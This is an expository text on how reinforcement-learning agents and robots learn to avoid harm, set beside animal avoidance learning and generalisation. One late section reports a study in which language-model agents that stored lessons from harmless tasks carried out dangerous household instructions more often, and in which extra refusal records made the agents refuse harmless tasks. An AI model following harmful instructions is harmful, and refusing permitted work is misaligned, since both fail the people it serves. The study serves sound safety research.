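The classic demonstration of an overwhelming penalty is Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted a five-fingered robot hand to press a block with more than 5 newtons of force without hitting it. They defined impact *m* as the rise in force from one time step to the next, and charged the hand

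$$\text{penalty} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{1+e^{2(m-2)}}\right) m$$

This formula barely penalizes small impacts. The penalty is 4.99 for jumping from 0 to 5 newtons in a single step, but 0.12 per step, or about 0.6 in total, for rising by 1 newton at a time. Success earned 1 point, so the agent netted about 0.4 for a gentle press, about −4 for a blow, and 0 for never touching the block.

The best policy was to press gently, but the hand didn't learn it. It received penalties for clumsy contact long before its first success, so it learned to avoid contact. Without the penalty, it learned the task quickly but hit the block hard.

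Adding a reward for curiosity helped only when the curiosity was about the impact penalty. Rewarding the hand for any surprising movement led it to explore unusual positions but touch little. The researchers then trained a second model to predict the impact penalty and rewarded the hand when the prediction was wrong. This bonus cancelled the penalty for mild impacts and still rewarded the surprise, while the penalty for hard impacts remained. With this bonus, the hand learned as fast as it had without any penalty, and it pressed gently.

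In a harder version, the block broke if the impact exceeded 3 newtons. Agents received a reward of 5 for success and a penalty of 0.5 for breaking the block. Agents trained on these rewards alone broke a few blocks and then stopped touching them, even though the reward was much larger than the penalty. Curiosity about the penalty again worked best, both in simulation and on a real hand, though the tests on the real hand used only three training runs per method and a single foam block.

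In a network, early burns can lower the value of touching in general. The Q-learning table doesn't have this problem, because a burn from C leaves the value of A unchanged. The problem still occurs with newer methods. *Trajectory First* (2025) sharply increased the collision penalty in a button-pressing task, and an existing algorithm called Domino then produced policies that never touched the button. When a search for successful movements came before RL, all the resulting policies pressed the button, although the higher penalty reduced their scores. The order of experience matters here because an agent that has already succeeded can weigh the penalty against the reward for success.

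### Learning reward and punishment separately

A single value also hides information. Zero could mean that an object is dull and harmless, or that it is both useful and dangerous. MaxPain, an extension of Q-learning, keeps the two apart. It splits the reward into a positive part *r*⁺ and a negative part *r*⁻, and learns a table for each:

$$Q^+(s,a) \leftarrow Q^+(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r^+ + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^+(s',a') - Q^+(s,a)\,\big]$$

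$$Q^-(s,a) \leftarrow Q^-(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r^- + \gamma \min_{a'} Q^-(s',a') - Q^-(s,a)\,\big]$$

The important change is the "min" in the second line. Suppose the gripper hovers over C and can either close, and receive −35 for the burn, or withdraw, and receive 0. Ordinary Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, so it rates hovering at 0. The punishment table uses the value of the most painful next action, so at a discount of 0.99 it rates hovering at −34.65. Punishment values therefore spread outward from C, and the robot keeps its distance. They can spread too far. At the same discount, a spot 100 steps away still has a punishment value of about −13, while at a discount of 0.9 its value is almost 0.

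The builder has to separate the benefit and harm in an outcome before adding them up. If the software receives C's outcome as a single −30, the reward table records 0 and omits the benefit of 5.

According to *A Story of Two Streams* (2019), MaxPain was inspired by neuroscience studies suggesting that brains process reward and punishment in separate systems. To choose an action, the robot mixes a reward-seeking policy with a pain-avoiding one. The mixing weight plays the same role as the penalty weight, so someone still has to decide how much the robot should prioritize avoiding pain over seeking reward.

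Wang and Uchibe (2026), in *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the two learners should influence each other during learning as well as when the robot acts. In their method, the reward-seeking policy π⁺ starts from the probabilities of the pain-avoiding policy, written ¬π⁻, and adjusts them:

$$\pi^+(a \mid s) \propto \neg\pi^-(a \mid s)\; e^{\,\eta\, Q^+(s,a)}$$

Suppose the pain-avoiding policy touches C 5% of the time, and the reward table gives 5 for touching and 0 for walking past. With η = 0.2, the combined policy touches C 12.5% of the time. With η = 1, it does so 89% of the time, because the reward outweighs the pain-avoiding policy's low probability of touching C. A small η therefore keeps the combined policy closer to the pain-avoiding one.

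This is risky early on, when the partner has learned almost nothing but may already favour a few actions strongly. Without a correction, the robot in a small grid maze took shortcuts and gave too little weight to collisions. Mixing the partner's probabilities with random choice, at a share of 30% to 60%, fixed this. Storing rewarding and painful experiences in separate memories also helped, because it kept the many uneventful moments from crowding out the painful ones.

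Wang and Uchibe then tested a neural-network version on a simulated wheeled robot in three mazes, with 5 points for reaching the goal and −0.5 for each collision. DQN, the standard deep version of Q-learning, took the longest routes and collided most. An earlier MaxPain variant cut collisions quickly, but its collision rate varied a lot in the hardest maze. The new method was slightly slower at first but ended up more stable, and its routes were competitive in length. Wang and Uchibe tuned its two main settings for this study but used the best settings from earlier work for the other methods, which may have given the new method a small advantage. The new method does not guarantee safety, and the robot still has to collide with things to learn.

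### Setting a limit on harm

Constrained RL gives the agent a damage budget, one of the four routes in OopsieVerse, and lets the algorithm find the weight. The usual way to keep the expected cost *c* below the limit *d* uses a Lagrange multiplier λ:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t - \lambda\Big(\sum_t \gamma^t c_t - d\Big)\Big]$$

λ plays the same role as the penalty weight, except that it rises when the agent exceeds the limit and falls when the agent stays below it.

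Suppose the builder allows the kitchen robot an average of 2 points of damage per round, and λ rises by 0.01 for each point above that and falls by 0.01 for each point below it. In the first round λ is 0, so the robot touches C and loses 35 points. This raises λ to 0.33, and touching C is now worth 5 − 0.33 × 35 ≈ −6.6. The robot then avoids C, but each round without damage lowers λ by 0.02. After ten such rounds, λ is 0.13, touching C is worth 0.45, and the robot touches it again. In the long run it touches C about once every 17.5 rounds, which averages the allowed 2 points per round.

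The algorithm keeps average damage within the limit the builder set, but the robot still takes damage up to that limit. A limit on average damage suits joint wear much better than contact with a hot plate, for which the right limit is 0.

Adjusting the penalty's weight automatically may also save labour more than it improves safety. In tests with walking robots, *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) found that two methods with adaptive weights kept within the limits throughout learning, but so did a well-chosen fixed penalty.

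Hu and colleagues limit predicted danger instead of actual damage. Their driving system, SAGE, contains several models that predict what will happen next. It combines the predicted chance of a safety violation, ĉ, with the models' uncertainty, σ̂, into a number that they call fear:

$$F = \beta\,\hat{c} + (1-\beta)\,\hat{\sigma}$$

With β at 0.5, a 10% chance of an accident and an uncertainty of 0.8 give a fear of 0.45. An unfamiliar scene can therefore raise fear even when the models predict little harm. During training, λ rises whenever average fear exceeds its target. If fear passes a second threshold at any moment, an expert driver takes over, and the system later learns from what the expert did. This threshold drops in situations the models have been predicting badly.

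SAGE was tested on 100 scenarios based on traffic recorded by Waymo, a self-driving car company. In the adversarial versions, other cars behaved more dangerously, for example by cutting in.

| Method | Collisions in normal traffic | Collisions in adversarial traffic | Average speed in adversarial traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, a standard RL algorithm | 21.2% | 43.8% | 8.38 m/s |
| FNI-RL, an earlier method that predicts danger | 12.4% | 29.0% | 8.07 m/s |
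| SAGE | 8.8% | 13.2% | 7.94 m/s |

SAGE drove only about 5% slower than SAC in adversarial traffic, so slow driving alone doesn't explain how it avoided collisions. On a real wheeled robot, it reached the goal in all 80 trials, compared with 47 for SAC and 70 for HG-DAgger, a method that imitates an expert's corrections. HG-DAgger's result suggests that expert help accounts for a good part of SAGE's lead over SAC, but these comparisons can't separate the effect of that help from the effect of the limit on fear. Hu and colleagues warn that fear may be wrong when sensors fail, and they don't claim to guarantee safety.

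### Remembering the worst outcome

An agent that judges actions by their average outcome can fail to avoid a danger that comes and goes. *On Avoidance Learning with Partial Observability* (Ameloot, 2016) gives an example with two actions. One always gives a reward of 1, while the other gives 5 for its first 800 uses, −10 for the next 800, and so on. Q-learning with a constant learning rate never settles on a value for the risky action. After each long run of good outcomes, its estimate is high again, so the agent still chooses the action when it turns harmful. A hot plate that someone leaves off for weeks at a time would cause the same problem.

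Matthias Heger proposed a remedy in 1994, which was to remember the highest cost each action has ever had:

$$W(a) \leftarrow \max\big(W(a),\ \text{cost}\big)$$

After one burn, W(C) is 35, and no number of harmless touches lowers it. The agent then picks the action with the smallest worst case. It learns to avoid the hot plate after a single burn, but it also treats a one-in-a-million accident like a certainty. A robot that works long enough will eventually drop or bump everything, so this rule would leave it with no good options.

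Ameloot simplifies the idea further with A-learning, which has no numerical parameters to tune. The agent starts with every action allowed. It rules out an action if harm follows, or if the action leads to a situation where it has already ruled out every action. It never restores a ruled-out action or tries one at random to explore.

The agent identifies situations by features, such as "metal" or "round", and an action stays available as long as at least one visible feature still allows it. After burning itself on a round metal plate, the agent rules out touching for both features. It can still pick up a metal spoon if "long" still allows touching.

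The agent has finitely many options and only removes them, so its list of options must eventually stop changing. Ameloot proves that if some set of choices reliably avoids all harm, A-learning never removes it. Once the list stops changing, the agent suffers no further harm from any starting point that still has actions left. However, the agent can't tell when this has happened, and the proof puts no limit on the injuries it suffers before then.

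Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, supply such a limit. Their damage signal is 1 for harm and 0 for no harm, and their simplest agent drops an action the first time it sees a 1. If action *a* does harm with probability μₐ, the agent uses it 1/μₐ times on average before dropping it. Across all the unsafe actions,

$$\text{expected uses of unsafe actions} \le \sum_a \frac{1}{\mu_a}$$

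On average, the agent needs one touch to identify an object that always burns, two for one that burns half the time, and ten for one that burns a tenth of the time. That makes 13 touches but only three burns, because the agent stops touching each object after its first burn. It never drops a safe action, and its total number of touches on harmful objects stays finite however long it works, whereas the robot that explores at random keeps making 20 per 1,000 steps. This limit doesn't guarantee survival, since three burns of 35 points each would still destroy the kitchen robot.

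Ruling out an action at the first sign of harm is too strict if every action carries some risk. Castellano and colleagues also describe a statistical test for this case. Suppose the builder tolerates burns on up to 10% of touches, and wants at most a 5% chance of ruling out an object that burns on 5% of touches or fewer. The test adds log(0.10/0.05) = 0.69 to an object's score for each burn and subtracts 0.05 for each harmless touch. It rules out the object when the score reaches log(1/0.05) = 3.0.

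Even though C burns every time, it would take five burns to reach 3.0, which is too many for a robot that can survive only two. If the builder protects only objects that burn on 1% of touches or fewer, each burn adds 2.3 and two are enough, but the test then gives no assurance about objects that burn on between 1% and 10% of touches.

For tasks with several steps, the same researchers use a barrier, which labels each action in a given situation as safe or forbidden. An action is also labelled forbidden if it can lead to a situation with no safe actions. *Assured RL* (2020), which combines the barrier with Q-learning, notes that the agent can recognise unsafe situations many steps before the damage. The expected time to find all forbidden actions is finite, but its bound grows with the number of situations, the delay before damage and the rarity of the events involved. The proof also assumes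 that the agent can try any action in any situation on request, which is possible only in a simulator.

*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) offers a less absolute version, designed for hospital patients. A separate value *Q_D* receives −1 when a patient dies and 0 otherwise, and the policy must satisfy

$$\pi(s,a) \le 1 + Q_D(s,a)$$

An action that always leads to death has a value of −1, so the policy must never choose it. If death follows 90% of the time, the policy may choose the action at most 10% of the time. The limit is loose for less deadly actions. If a cable destroyed the robot on one touch in ten, touching it would have a value of −0.1, and the robot could touch it up to 90% of the time.

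The argument for learning only what to avoid is that deciding what is safe can require far less knowledge than deciding what is best. *Medical Dead-ends* shows that it can be an exponentially smaller problem, but for agents that use tables and initially treat every untried action as fatal. Such an agent would start by avoiding every object on the worktop. The result's assumptions may not hold for neural networks.

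### Learning from failed runs without copying them

A builder may also have recordings of earlier runs, including some that ended in damage. It is tempting to train on everything, but a failed run mainly shows what to avoid. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, studied how to use both kinds of recording with an algorithm that learns from a fixed dataset. The algorithm trains networks to estimate values, then trains a policy to imitate recorded actions. Each action gets a weight of

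$$e^{\,\beta A(s,a)}$$

where the advantage *A* measures how much better the action is than usual in that situation.

This weight is never negative. With β = 1, an action with an advantage of −0.5 still gets a weight of 0.61, and one with −3 gets 0.05. A recorded failure can therefore pull the policy weakly towards the actions it contains, but can't push the policy away from them.

The solution was to train the value networks on collisions but have the policy imitate only successful runs. Collisions still affect the policy indirectly. If a successful run passed close to an obstacle where other runs crashed, the values there drop and the policy imitates that stretch less. In the kitchen, a recording of the burn would lower the value of reaching for C, but the robot would never practise the reach.

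They recorded 200,000 steps from a simulated robot crossing a cluttered room, a tenth of them from runs that ended in a collision. They then tested four ways of using the data in three rooms:

| Training method | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions train values only | 85.33% | 10.89% |
| Same algorithm, successful runs only | 83.27% | 12.33% |
| Plain imitation of successful runs | 82.22% | 13.11% |
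| Same algorithm, all runs mixed | 80.80% | 14.80% |

Training on successful and failed runs mixed together led to more collisions than training on successful runs alone. Using the failures properly reduced collisions by 1.44 percentage points compared with successful runs alone, a modest gain given that results for the latter typically varied by 2.71 points. Chance is a less likely explanation because the same method had the fewest collisions in all three rooms and simple mixing always had the most. In the most difficult room, collisions fell from 27.4% to 25.3%.

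The proportion of failures may matter too. In the best method, collisions made up only 1.5% of the data in each update of the value networks, or about four examples out of 256, because Wang and colleagues didn't want to make the robot overcautious. Simple mixing would include about 26. Some of the harm from mixing could therefore come from too many failures in each batch, and the experiment doesn't separate this from the effect of imitating failures.

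## Learning avoidance from a single harmful encounter

The kitchen robot needed two burns to learn to avoid object C at a learning rate of 0.1, and 16 at a rate of 0.01. A day-old chick learns to avoid a bitter object after pecking it once. Experimenters have used this one-peck learning since 1969 because the encounter is brief, so they know when the chick learned, and because there are no later encounters to confuse the result.

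### One bitter peck

Newly hatched chicks peck at almost any small object. Mileusnic and Rose (2010), in *The Chick as a Model for the Study of the Cellular Mechanisms*, describe how their laboratory uses this tendency. The experimenter offers each chick a small, dry white bead and keeps the chicks that peck it. The experimenter then offers each of these chicks a larger coloured or chrome bead coated in methyl anthranilate, a bitter but non-toxic liquid. The chick pecks within ten seconds, then backs away, shakes its head and wipes its bill. Hours or days later, the experimenter tests the chick with a similar bead that is clean and dry. Each chick usually goes through this only once.

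Chicks that pecked the bitter bead refuse the dry one at the test but still peck beads of other colours, so they haven't simply lost interest in pecking. Control chicks that pecked a bead coated in water still peck the dry one. The avoidance lasts only if the chick also sees something to associate with the bad taste. In *A comparison of protocols for passive and discriminative avoidance learning tasks*, Gibbs, Johnston and colleagues (2008) report that pecking stopped for five minutes at most when experimenters put the liquid in a chick's bill on a cotton bud without letting the chick see it.

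### One step onto a shocked floor

The usual experiment with rats relies on their preference for the dark. In *The inhibitory avoidance discrimination task to investigate accuracy of memory*, Atucha and Roozendaal (2015) placed rats in the lit end of a long box. On average, the rats took 14 seconds to step through a doorway into the dark end, where the door closed behind them and the floor gave them a single one-second shock. Two days later, they waited an average of 350 seconds before stepping through the same doorway.

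For a rat to learn to avoid a box, the shock has to happen there. *Early life experiences selectively mature learning and memory abilities* (Bessières, Travaglia and colleagues, 2020) reports that young rats that had received a shock without exploring the box showed no unusual hesitation when they later entered it, and neither did untrained rats.

Whether a single shock produces lasting avoidance also depends on age. Rats trained at 17 days old forgot a single shock within a day, but a second shock a day or two after the first produced lasting avoidance. By 24 days old, one shock was enough. A reminder shock more than a week later restored the younger rats' avoidance, so some of their forgetting was a failure to retrieve a memory that still existed.

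### How long one lesson lasts

Stronger harm generally produces longer avoidance. The figures for rats come from *Lateral Habenula determines long-term storage of aversive memories* (Tomaiuolo, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2014). The experiment used a version in which the rat steps down from a platform onto a floor that delivers a shock.

| Single encounter | How long the avoidance lasts |
|---|---|
| Chick, undiluted bitter liquid | At least nine days |
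| Chick, 10% liquid, Open University | Up to eight hours |
| Chick, 20% liquid, Monash University | About 30 minutes |
| Rat, shock of 0.8 milliamps | Seven days or longer |
| Rat, shock of 0.4 milliamps | One to two days |

Unexpectedly, avoidance wore off sooner after the stronger of the two diluted doses. Gibbs and colleagues suspect that the chicks' earlier experience explains this. The Monash chicks had already pecked a clean bead of the same kind, so when the memory faded they went back to something they had liked. The bitter bead was new to the Open University chicks. Mice that already knew a flavour were similarly slow to associate it with an illness.

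Repetition can make up for a weak dose. Chicks formed a lasting memory after two encounters with the 20% liquid, 15 minutes apart, but needed at least three with the 10% liquid. In an unpublished experiment, three encounters with the undiluted liquid made chicks avoid the safe blue bead as well as the bitter red one.

Whether a chick counts as having forgotten also depends on the measure. Gibbs (2016), in *Role of Glycogenolysis in Memory and Learning*, gives a chick a score of 1 if it pecks only the safe blue bead and 0.5 if it pecks the blue and red beads equally. In an experiment with a 33% solution, the proportion of chicks that refused the red bead altogether fell from 73% to 39% within a day, so by that measure most had forgotten. But the score fell only from 0.90 to 0.81, so chicks that did peck the red bead still preferred the blue one.

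Tomaiuolo and colleagues found that forming a memory and making it last are partly separate processes. They switched off the lateral habenula, a small brain region that signals bad outcomes, while rats received the stronger shock. The rats avoided the floor normally the next day but not a week later. A robot's builder could also separate the two processes by having the robot record every burn immediately and letting the burn's severity determine how long the record affects its behavior.

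### Object, place or action

From one bad experience, chicks learn mainly about the object involved, which they recognise largely by its colour. In *Accurate Visual Memory of Colors in Controlling the Pecking Behavior* (2000), quail chicks pecked a bitter green bead once. Up to an hour later, at least 80% of them avoided a green bead, but only about 20% avoided a yellow one. After a day, more than half avoided the yellow bead too.

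The chicks' avoidance also depended on how the bead was presented. The experimenters had presented the bitter bead on a rod. Fifteen minutes later, 35% of the chicks that refused a green bead on a rod pecked at green beads glued to a card on the floor. *Conspicuousness of distasteful prey affects the strength and durability* reports that chicks learned more strongly, and remembered for longer, when a distasteful bead stood out from its background.

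The rats learned that a particular place was dangerous. When Atucha and Roozendaal put shocked rats in a similar box with different wall markings and a taped-over gap in the floor, the rats stepped into the dark end after 11 seconds, as if they had never been shocked. Both boxes required the same movement, so the rats hadn't simply learned that stepping through a doorway is dangerous.

The rats could, however, also learn to avoid a safe place. Some visited a safe box one minute before being shocked in another box. Two days later, they waited about 255 seconds in both, compared with 13 seconds in a box they had never seen, which suggests that they recognized the boxes but did not remember where the shock had happened. When the visits were two minutes apart, rats waited significantly longer in the shock box than in the safe one. A robot can avoid this mistake if it keeps a log of its contacts.

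These animals can learn from one trial partly because they already divide the world into things and places to which they can attribute harm, though Mileusnic and Rose warn that learning in general usually takes repeated trials. A robot also needs some prior structure to learn from one burn, and the main ways of building such a robot differ in where that structure comes from.

### Setting the learning rate near 1

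The simplest method is to raise the learning rate to 1, so that an action's value becomes its latest outcome. This works better with a table of values than with a neural network, where such a large correction could also change the values learned for other objects.

Even in a table, a rate of 1 leaves no protection against noise. Suppose bowl B brings 5 on 19 touches out of 20 but slips on the other one, for an outcome of −15. On average, handling it is worth

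$$0.95 \times 5 + 0.05 \times (-15) = 4$$

After the first slip, a robot with a learning rate of 1 values the bowl at −15 and never touches it again, so it misses an average of 4 points per round. At a rate of 0.1, the slip lowers the value only from 5 to 3, and the robot keeps handling the bowl.

More generally, if the outcomes of an action have a standard deviation of σ and the robot keeps repeating it, the learned value settles into fluctuations with a standard deviation of

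$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}}$$

For the bowl, σ is 4.4, so the value fluctuates by about 4.4 at a learning rate of 1 and by about 1 at a rate of 0.1.

A rate of 1 also lets one touch of the cold plate erase the lesson. To prevent this, the builder could use a rate of 1 for bad surprises and 0.1 for good ones. One cold touch would then raise C's value only from −30 to −26.5, and it would take 19 of them to make the robot reach for the plate again. But the bowl's value would still drop to −15 after one slip, and it would need 14 good touches to recover, which the robot won't make because it now avoids the bowl.

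### Storing the burn as an event

An episodic memory stores the slip and the 19 good touches as separate records, which the robot can average when needed. If all the records count equally, the average is 4, and the robot keeps using the bowl. If the robot's only record of touching C is a burn, that is enough to stop it from touching C again.

The difficulty is deciding which records apply to an object that isn't quite the same. Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2021), in *SpeedyIBL*, give formulas for this from instance-based learning, a theory of how people make decisions from experience. Each record contains a situation, an action and an outcome *x*. When the agent considers an action, it gives each record an activation *A*, which is higher for recent events and for situations like the present one. For events that happened once, and leaving out random noise,

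$$A_i = -d \ln(\text{age}_i) + \text{similarity}_i$$

Here *d* sets how fast records fade, and similarity is 0 for a perfect match and negative otherwise. The activations determine each record's share *P* of the total weight, and the value of the action is the weighted average of the outcomes:

$$P_i = \frac{e^{A_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{A_j/\tau}} \qquad V = \sum_i P_i\,x_i$$

A low τ lets the most active record dominate, while a high τ spreads the weight more evenly.

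Suppose the robot sees a dark, round plate that looks just like C and considers touching it. The robot has three records, and the builder has set *d* to 0.5 and τ to 1.

| Record | Outcome | Age in minutes | Similarity | Weight | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touched hot plate C | −30 | 100 | 0 | 0.100 | 50% |
| Moved a steel tray | 5 | 25 | −1 | 0.074 | 37% |
| Moved bowl B | 5 | 4 | −3 | 0.025 | 13% |

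The value of touching the plate is about −12.6, so the robot walks past. It has learned this from one burn, without any training.

If the burn had happened a week ago, its share would be 9% and the value would be 1.8, so the robot would touch the plate even though its record of the burn is intact and matches perfectly. Setting *d* to 0 removes the effect of age, and the value is −19.7 however old the burn is. This setting suits a robot much better than it suits a model of human memory, but a robot that never discounts old burns will also keep avoiding a plate that someone has since repaired.

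When no record is similar enough, the agent needs a default value for the action. A high default makes it explore new objects, while a negative one makes it avoid them all.

In 2017, Pritzel and colleagues at DeepMind applied the same idea to deep RL in neural episodic control. A network converts each game image into a list of numbers, and the agent averages the values stored with the closest lists in its memory. The agent learned Atari games faster than DQN early in training. However, the network still had to learn gradually which images count as similar, so the agent could store an event immediately but not yet reliably retrieve it in similar situations.

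### Learning rules about kinds of objects

A person who loses a video game by touching a red block will usually avoid all red blocks from then on. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, built an agent called EMPA that learns in a similar way. It describes a game in terms of kinds of objects, what happens when two kinds touch, and what counts as winning or losing. "Touching red kills" becomes two rules:

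- When the player's character touches a red object, the character is destroyed.
- The game is lost when the number of player characters reaches zero.

EMPA infers these rules with Bayesian inference. It considers 14 possible effects of contact, such as bouncing, teleporting or destroying. A set of rules gets a likelihood of 1 − ε if it explains everything that happened in a collision and predicted nothing that didn't happen, and a small ε otherwise. Suppose that exactly one effect applies, all 14 are equally likely at first, and ε is 0.01. After one fatal contact, the probability of "destroy" is

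$$\frac{0.99}{0.99 + 13 \times 0.01} \approx 0.88$$

After two contacts, the probability is 0.999. EMPA acts on the most probable rule, so one contact is enough. The rule applies to every red object, including those in levels the agent hasn't reached.

EMPA chooses its actions by using the rules to simulate what would happen next and searching for a sequence that leads to a win or reveals something new. It gives a simulated loss a value of minus infinity and never searches beyond it. It also replans if a dangerous object within three squares isn't where it predicted. Unlike Q-learning, EMPA doesn't need the penalty to spread backwards over many episodes, because the simulation shows the danger in advance.

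Tsividis and colleagues tested EMPA on 90 simple games and compared it with 300 people, about 20 per game. Every object appeared as a plain coloured block, so players couldn't recognise a monster by its shape. People touched objects that caused an immediate loss only a few times across all their attempts, and EMPA touched them about as often. DDQN, a standard deep RL algorithm of the time, typically touched them hundreds or thousands of times before learning to avoid them.

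The researchers also measured learning efficiency, which is higher when a player completes more levels in fewer steps. EMPA was within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 of the 90 games, and more efficient than people on roughly two-thirds. DDQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. Rainbow, a newer deep RL algorithm, did no better on average.

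Much of this gap comes from what EMPA knew at the start. It received a list of objects and their positions, while DDQN worked from images. EMPA also knew which object it controlled and which were walls, and it assumed that only contact causes effects. Tsividis and colleagues meant the comparison to show how much prior knowledge can help, not to be a fair contest. EMPA's planner also had up to 24 hours of computing time per game.

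In *Learning to Play Video Games with Intuitive Physics Priors*, Jaiswal and Srivastava (2024) gave an ordinary Q-learning agent object categories such as "static", "moving and good" and "moving and bad". In a version of Space Invaders, the agent earned the maximum score, even when the researchers changed the objects' colours, sizes or images. DQN earned 51% of the maximum in the original game and about 30% in the altered versions. The categories helped the agent transfer what it had learned, but they didn't enable it to learn from a single encounter. The researchers trained both agents for a million passes through the game loop.

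EMPA deliberately touches every kind of object it hasn't touched before, because it can learn so much from one contact. This makes sense in a game where the player can start again, but in the kitchen it would lead the robot to touch the frayed cable.

EMPA also assumes that the same contact always has the same effect. When a rule fails, it searches for an exception that depends on the agent's condition, such as whether it is carrying a key. If plate C failed to burn the robot one day, EMPA could infer that an oven glove had protected the robot, but not that the plate was switched off.

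More recent systems have a language model write the rules as ordinary code, which can describe almost any condition. In TheoryCoder (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes a Python program that predicts the effects of actions, and a planner uses the program to solve grid-world games. PoE-World (Piriyakulkij and colleagues, 2025) combines many short programs and gives more weight to those that predict well. This lets it represent chance events, and the researchers used it to play the Atari games Pong and Montezuma's Revenge after only a few observations.

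After one burn, a program for the kitchen could contain the rule "if the plate is on and the robot touches it, subtract 35 from health" or the rule "touching anything at the left end of the worktop burns". Both fit the data equally well, so the language model has to choose between them using its prior knowledge of kitchens.

### Writing the lesson down in words

A robot controlled by a language model can also store its lesson as a sentence, such as "The black plate by the sink burned me; check the lamp before touching it." Reflexion (Shinn et al., 2023) made this approach popular. After a failed attempt, the model writes a short explanation of what went wrong and reads it before trying again. With up to 12 attempts per task, a Reflexion agent completed 130 of 134 simulated household tasks. Voyager, a Minecraft agent from the same year, stored programs that had worked and reused them in later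 tasks.

The lesson is stored as text and doesn't change the model's weights, so the builder can read it, correct it, delete it or copy it to another robot within seconds. But it affects behaviour only when it is in the model's input. If the memory search doesn't find it, perhaps because the robot now describes the plate as a "ceramic hob", the robot will act as if it had never been burned. Changing the weights affects every decision without a lookup, but it usually takes many examples and is harder to undo. Zhu and colleagues' FAULT turns written diagnoses into penalties that gradually change the weights.

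Written experience can also make an agent less safe. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents carry out harmless household tasks in a simulator, store lessons from them and look up the three most relevant lessons at each later step. They then gave the agents dangerous household instructions that weren't among the earlier tasks and measured how often the agents carried them out. As a control, they replaced the lessons with extra general instructions of the same length.

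| Model | No lessons | Extra text instead | Own lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21.2% | 23.4% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.1% | 26.8% | 36.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.5% | 24.5% | 32.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.3% | 22.7% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.6% | 16.0% | 24.5% |

Every model became more likely to carry out dangerous instructions after learning from its own harmless experience. Extra text alone had little effect or made the agents slightly safer, so the content of the lessons caused the change, not the length of the input. In tests on web tasks, retrieving more lessons made GPT-4o behave less safely.

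The researchers then examined cases in which a lesson turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Some lessons described actions, such as lighting something, that were harmless in their original setting but dangerous in the new one. Others contained only a general routine, like opening a container and placing an object inside. Because the lessons came from completed tasks, they mostly described how to carry out a task and rarely when to stop.

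Part of the increase reflects greater competence. In 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the lesson mainly helped the agent format its commands correctly. Before the lesson, the agent had been safe in these cases only because it failed to do so. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may respond differently.

The agents in this study were following dangerous instructions, whereas the kitchen robot has to avoid damage during ordinary work. But its memory would have a similar imbalance. After a month, it might contain hundreds of notes about successful pickups and only one about a burn. If the robot retrieves three notes about round metal objects it has moved, they could lead it to pick up C.

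The builder could have the robot search separately for warnings before each action, so that records of successes can't displace them. But adding more warnings can make a robot overcautious. When Zhao and colleagues included records of refusals in the agents' memories, the agents behaved more safely but also began refusing harmless tasks.

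## Extending avoidance to similar objects and learning from others' injuries

A robot burned by plate C needs to avoid other hot plates while still handling harmless objects that resemble C. Animals usually avoid an object more strongly the more it resembles the one that hurt them, a pattern psychologists call a generalisation gradient. According to *The impact of emotional valence on generalization gradients*, this pattern appears across species and for features such as colour, sound and the tilt of a line.

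### How far a lesson spreads

In 1987, Roger Shepard proposed that generalisation usually falls exponentially with distance:

$$\text{generalisation} = e^{-d}$$

Here *d* is psychological distance, or how different two things seem to the learner. In *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023) tested this with photographs of animals, fruits and vegetables. They told 2,406 people that the animal in one photo had a made-up enzyme, for instance, and asked how likely the animal in another photo was to have it too. An exponential curve fitted these ratings and an older set of similarity ratings with an average correlation of 0.96 after correction for noise. The researchers calculated the distances from the same ratings, so the result supports the shape of the curve more than the idea that distance matters.

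Norbury, Robbins and Seymour (2018), in *Value generalization in human avoidance learning*, showed volunteers flower-like shapes, some of which were usually followed by a shock or a small loss of money. Volunteers could press a button to prevent the harm, but every five presses brought one extra shock or loss. Occasionally a new shape appeared that was difficult but possible to tell from a dangerous one. The 26 people tested in the laboratory avoided these new shapes 22% of the time, about as often as expected if they were only mistaking them for dangerous ones, while the 482 people tested online avoided them 63% of the time.

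In both groups, a model in which the learned value also spread to similar shapes explained the choices better than confusion alone. Harm spread much further than safety, with a width of 0.75 after a shock and 0.03 after a safe outcome in the laboratory group. A robot built this way would avoid many plates after one burn, but touching a cool plate would teach it little about whether other plates are safe.

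The gradient doesn't always peak at the object that did the harm. Verra, Spitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Increased generalisation in trait anxiety is driven by aversive value transfer*, played 140 people a scream after a shape of medium spikiness, then asked what they expected from rounder and spikier ones. In 55% of cases, expectations kept rising towards one end of the range, so people feared an extreme shape more than the one paired with the scream. This is the right pattern for heat. After a burn at 75 degrees, a robot should expect a worse burn from a plate at 90, but a gradient that peaks at 75 would lead it to treat the hotter plate as safer.

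### How likely a burn has to be

A gradient gives the robot a probability, and it still has to decide whether to touch the object. Suppose handling an object brings 5 and a burn costs 30. If the object burns with probability *p*, handling it is worth

$$5 - 30p$$

Walking past is worth 0, so the robot should avoid the object when *p* exceeds 5/30, or 1/6.

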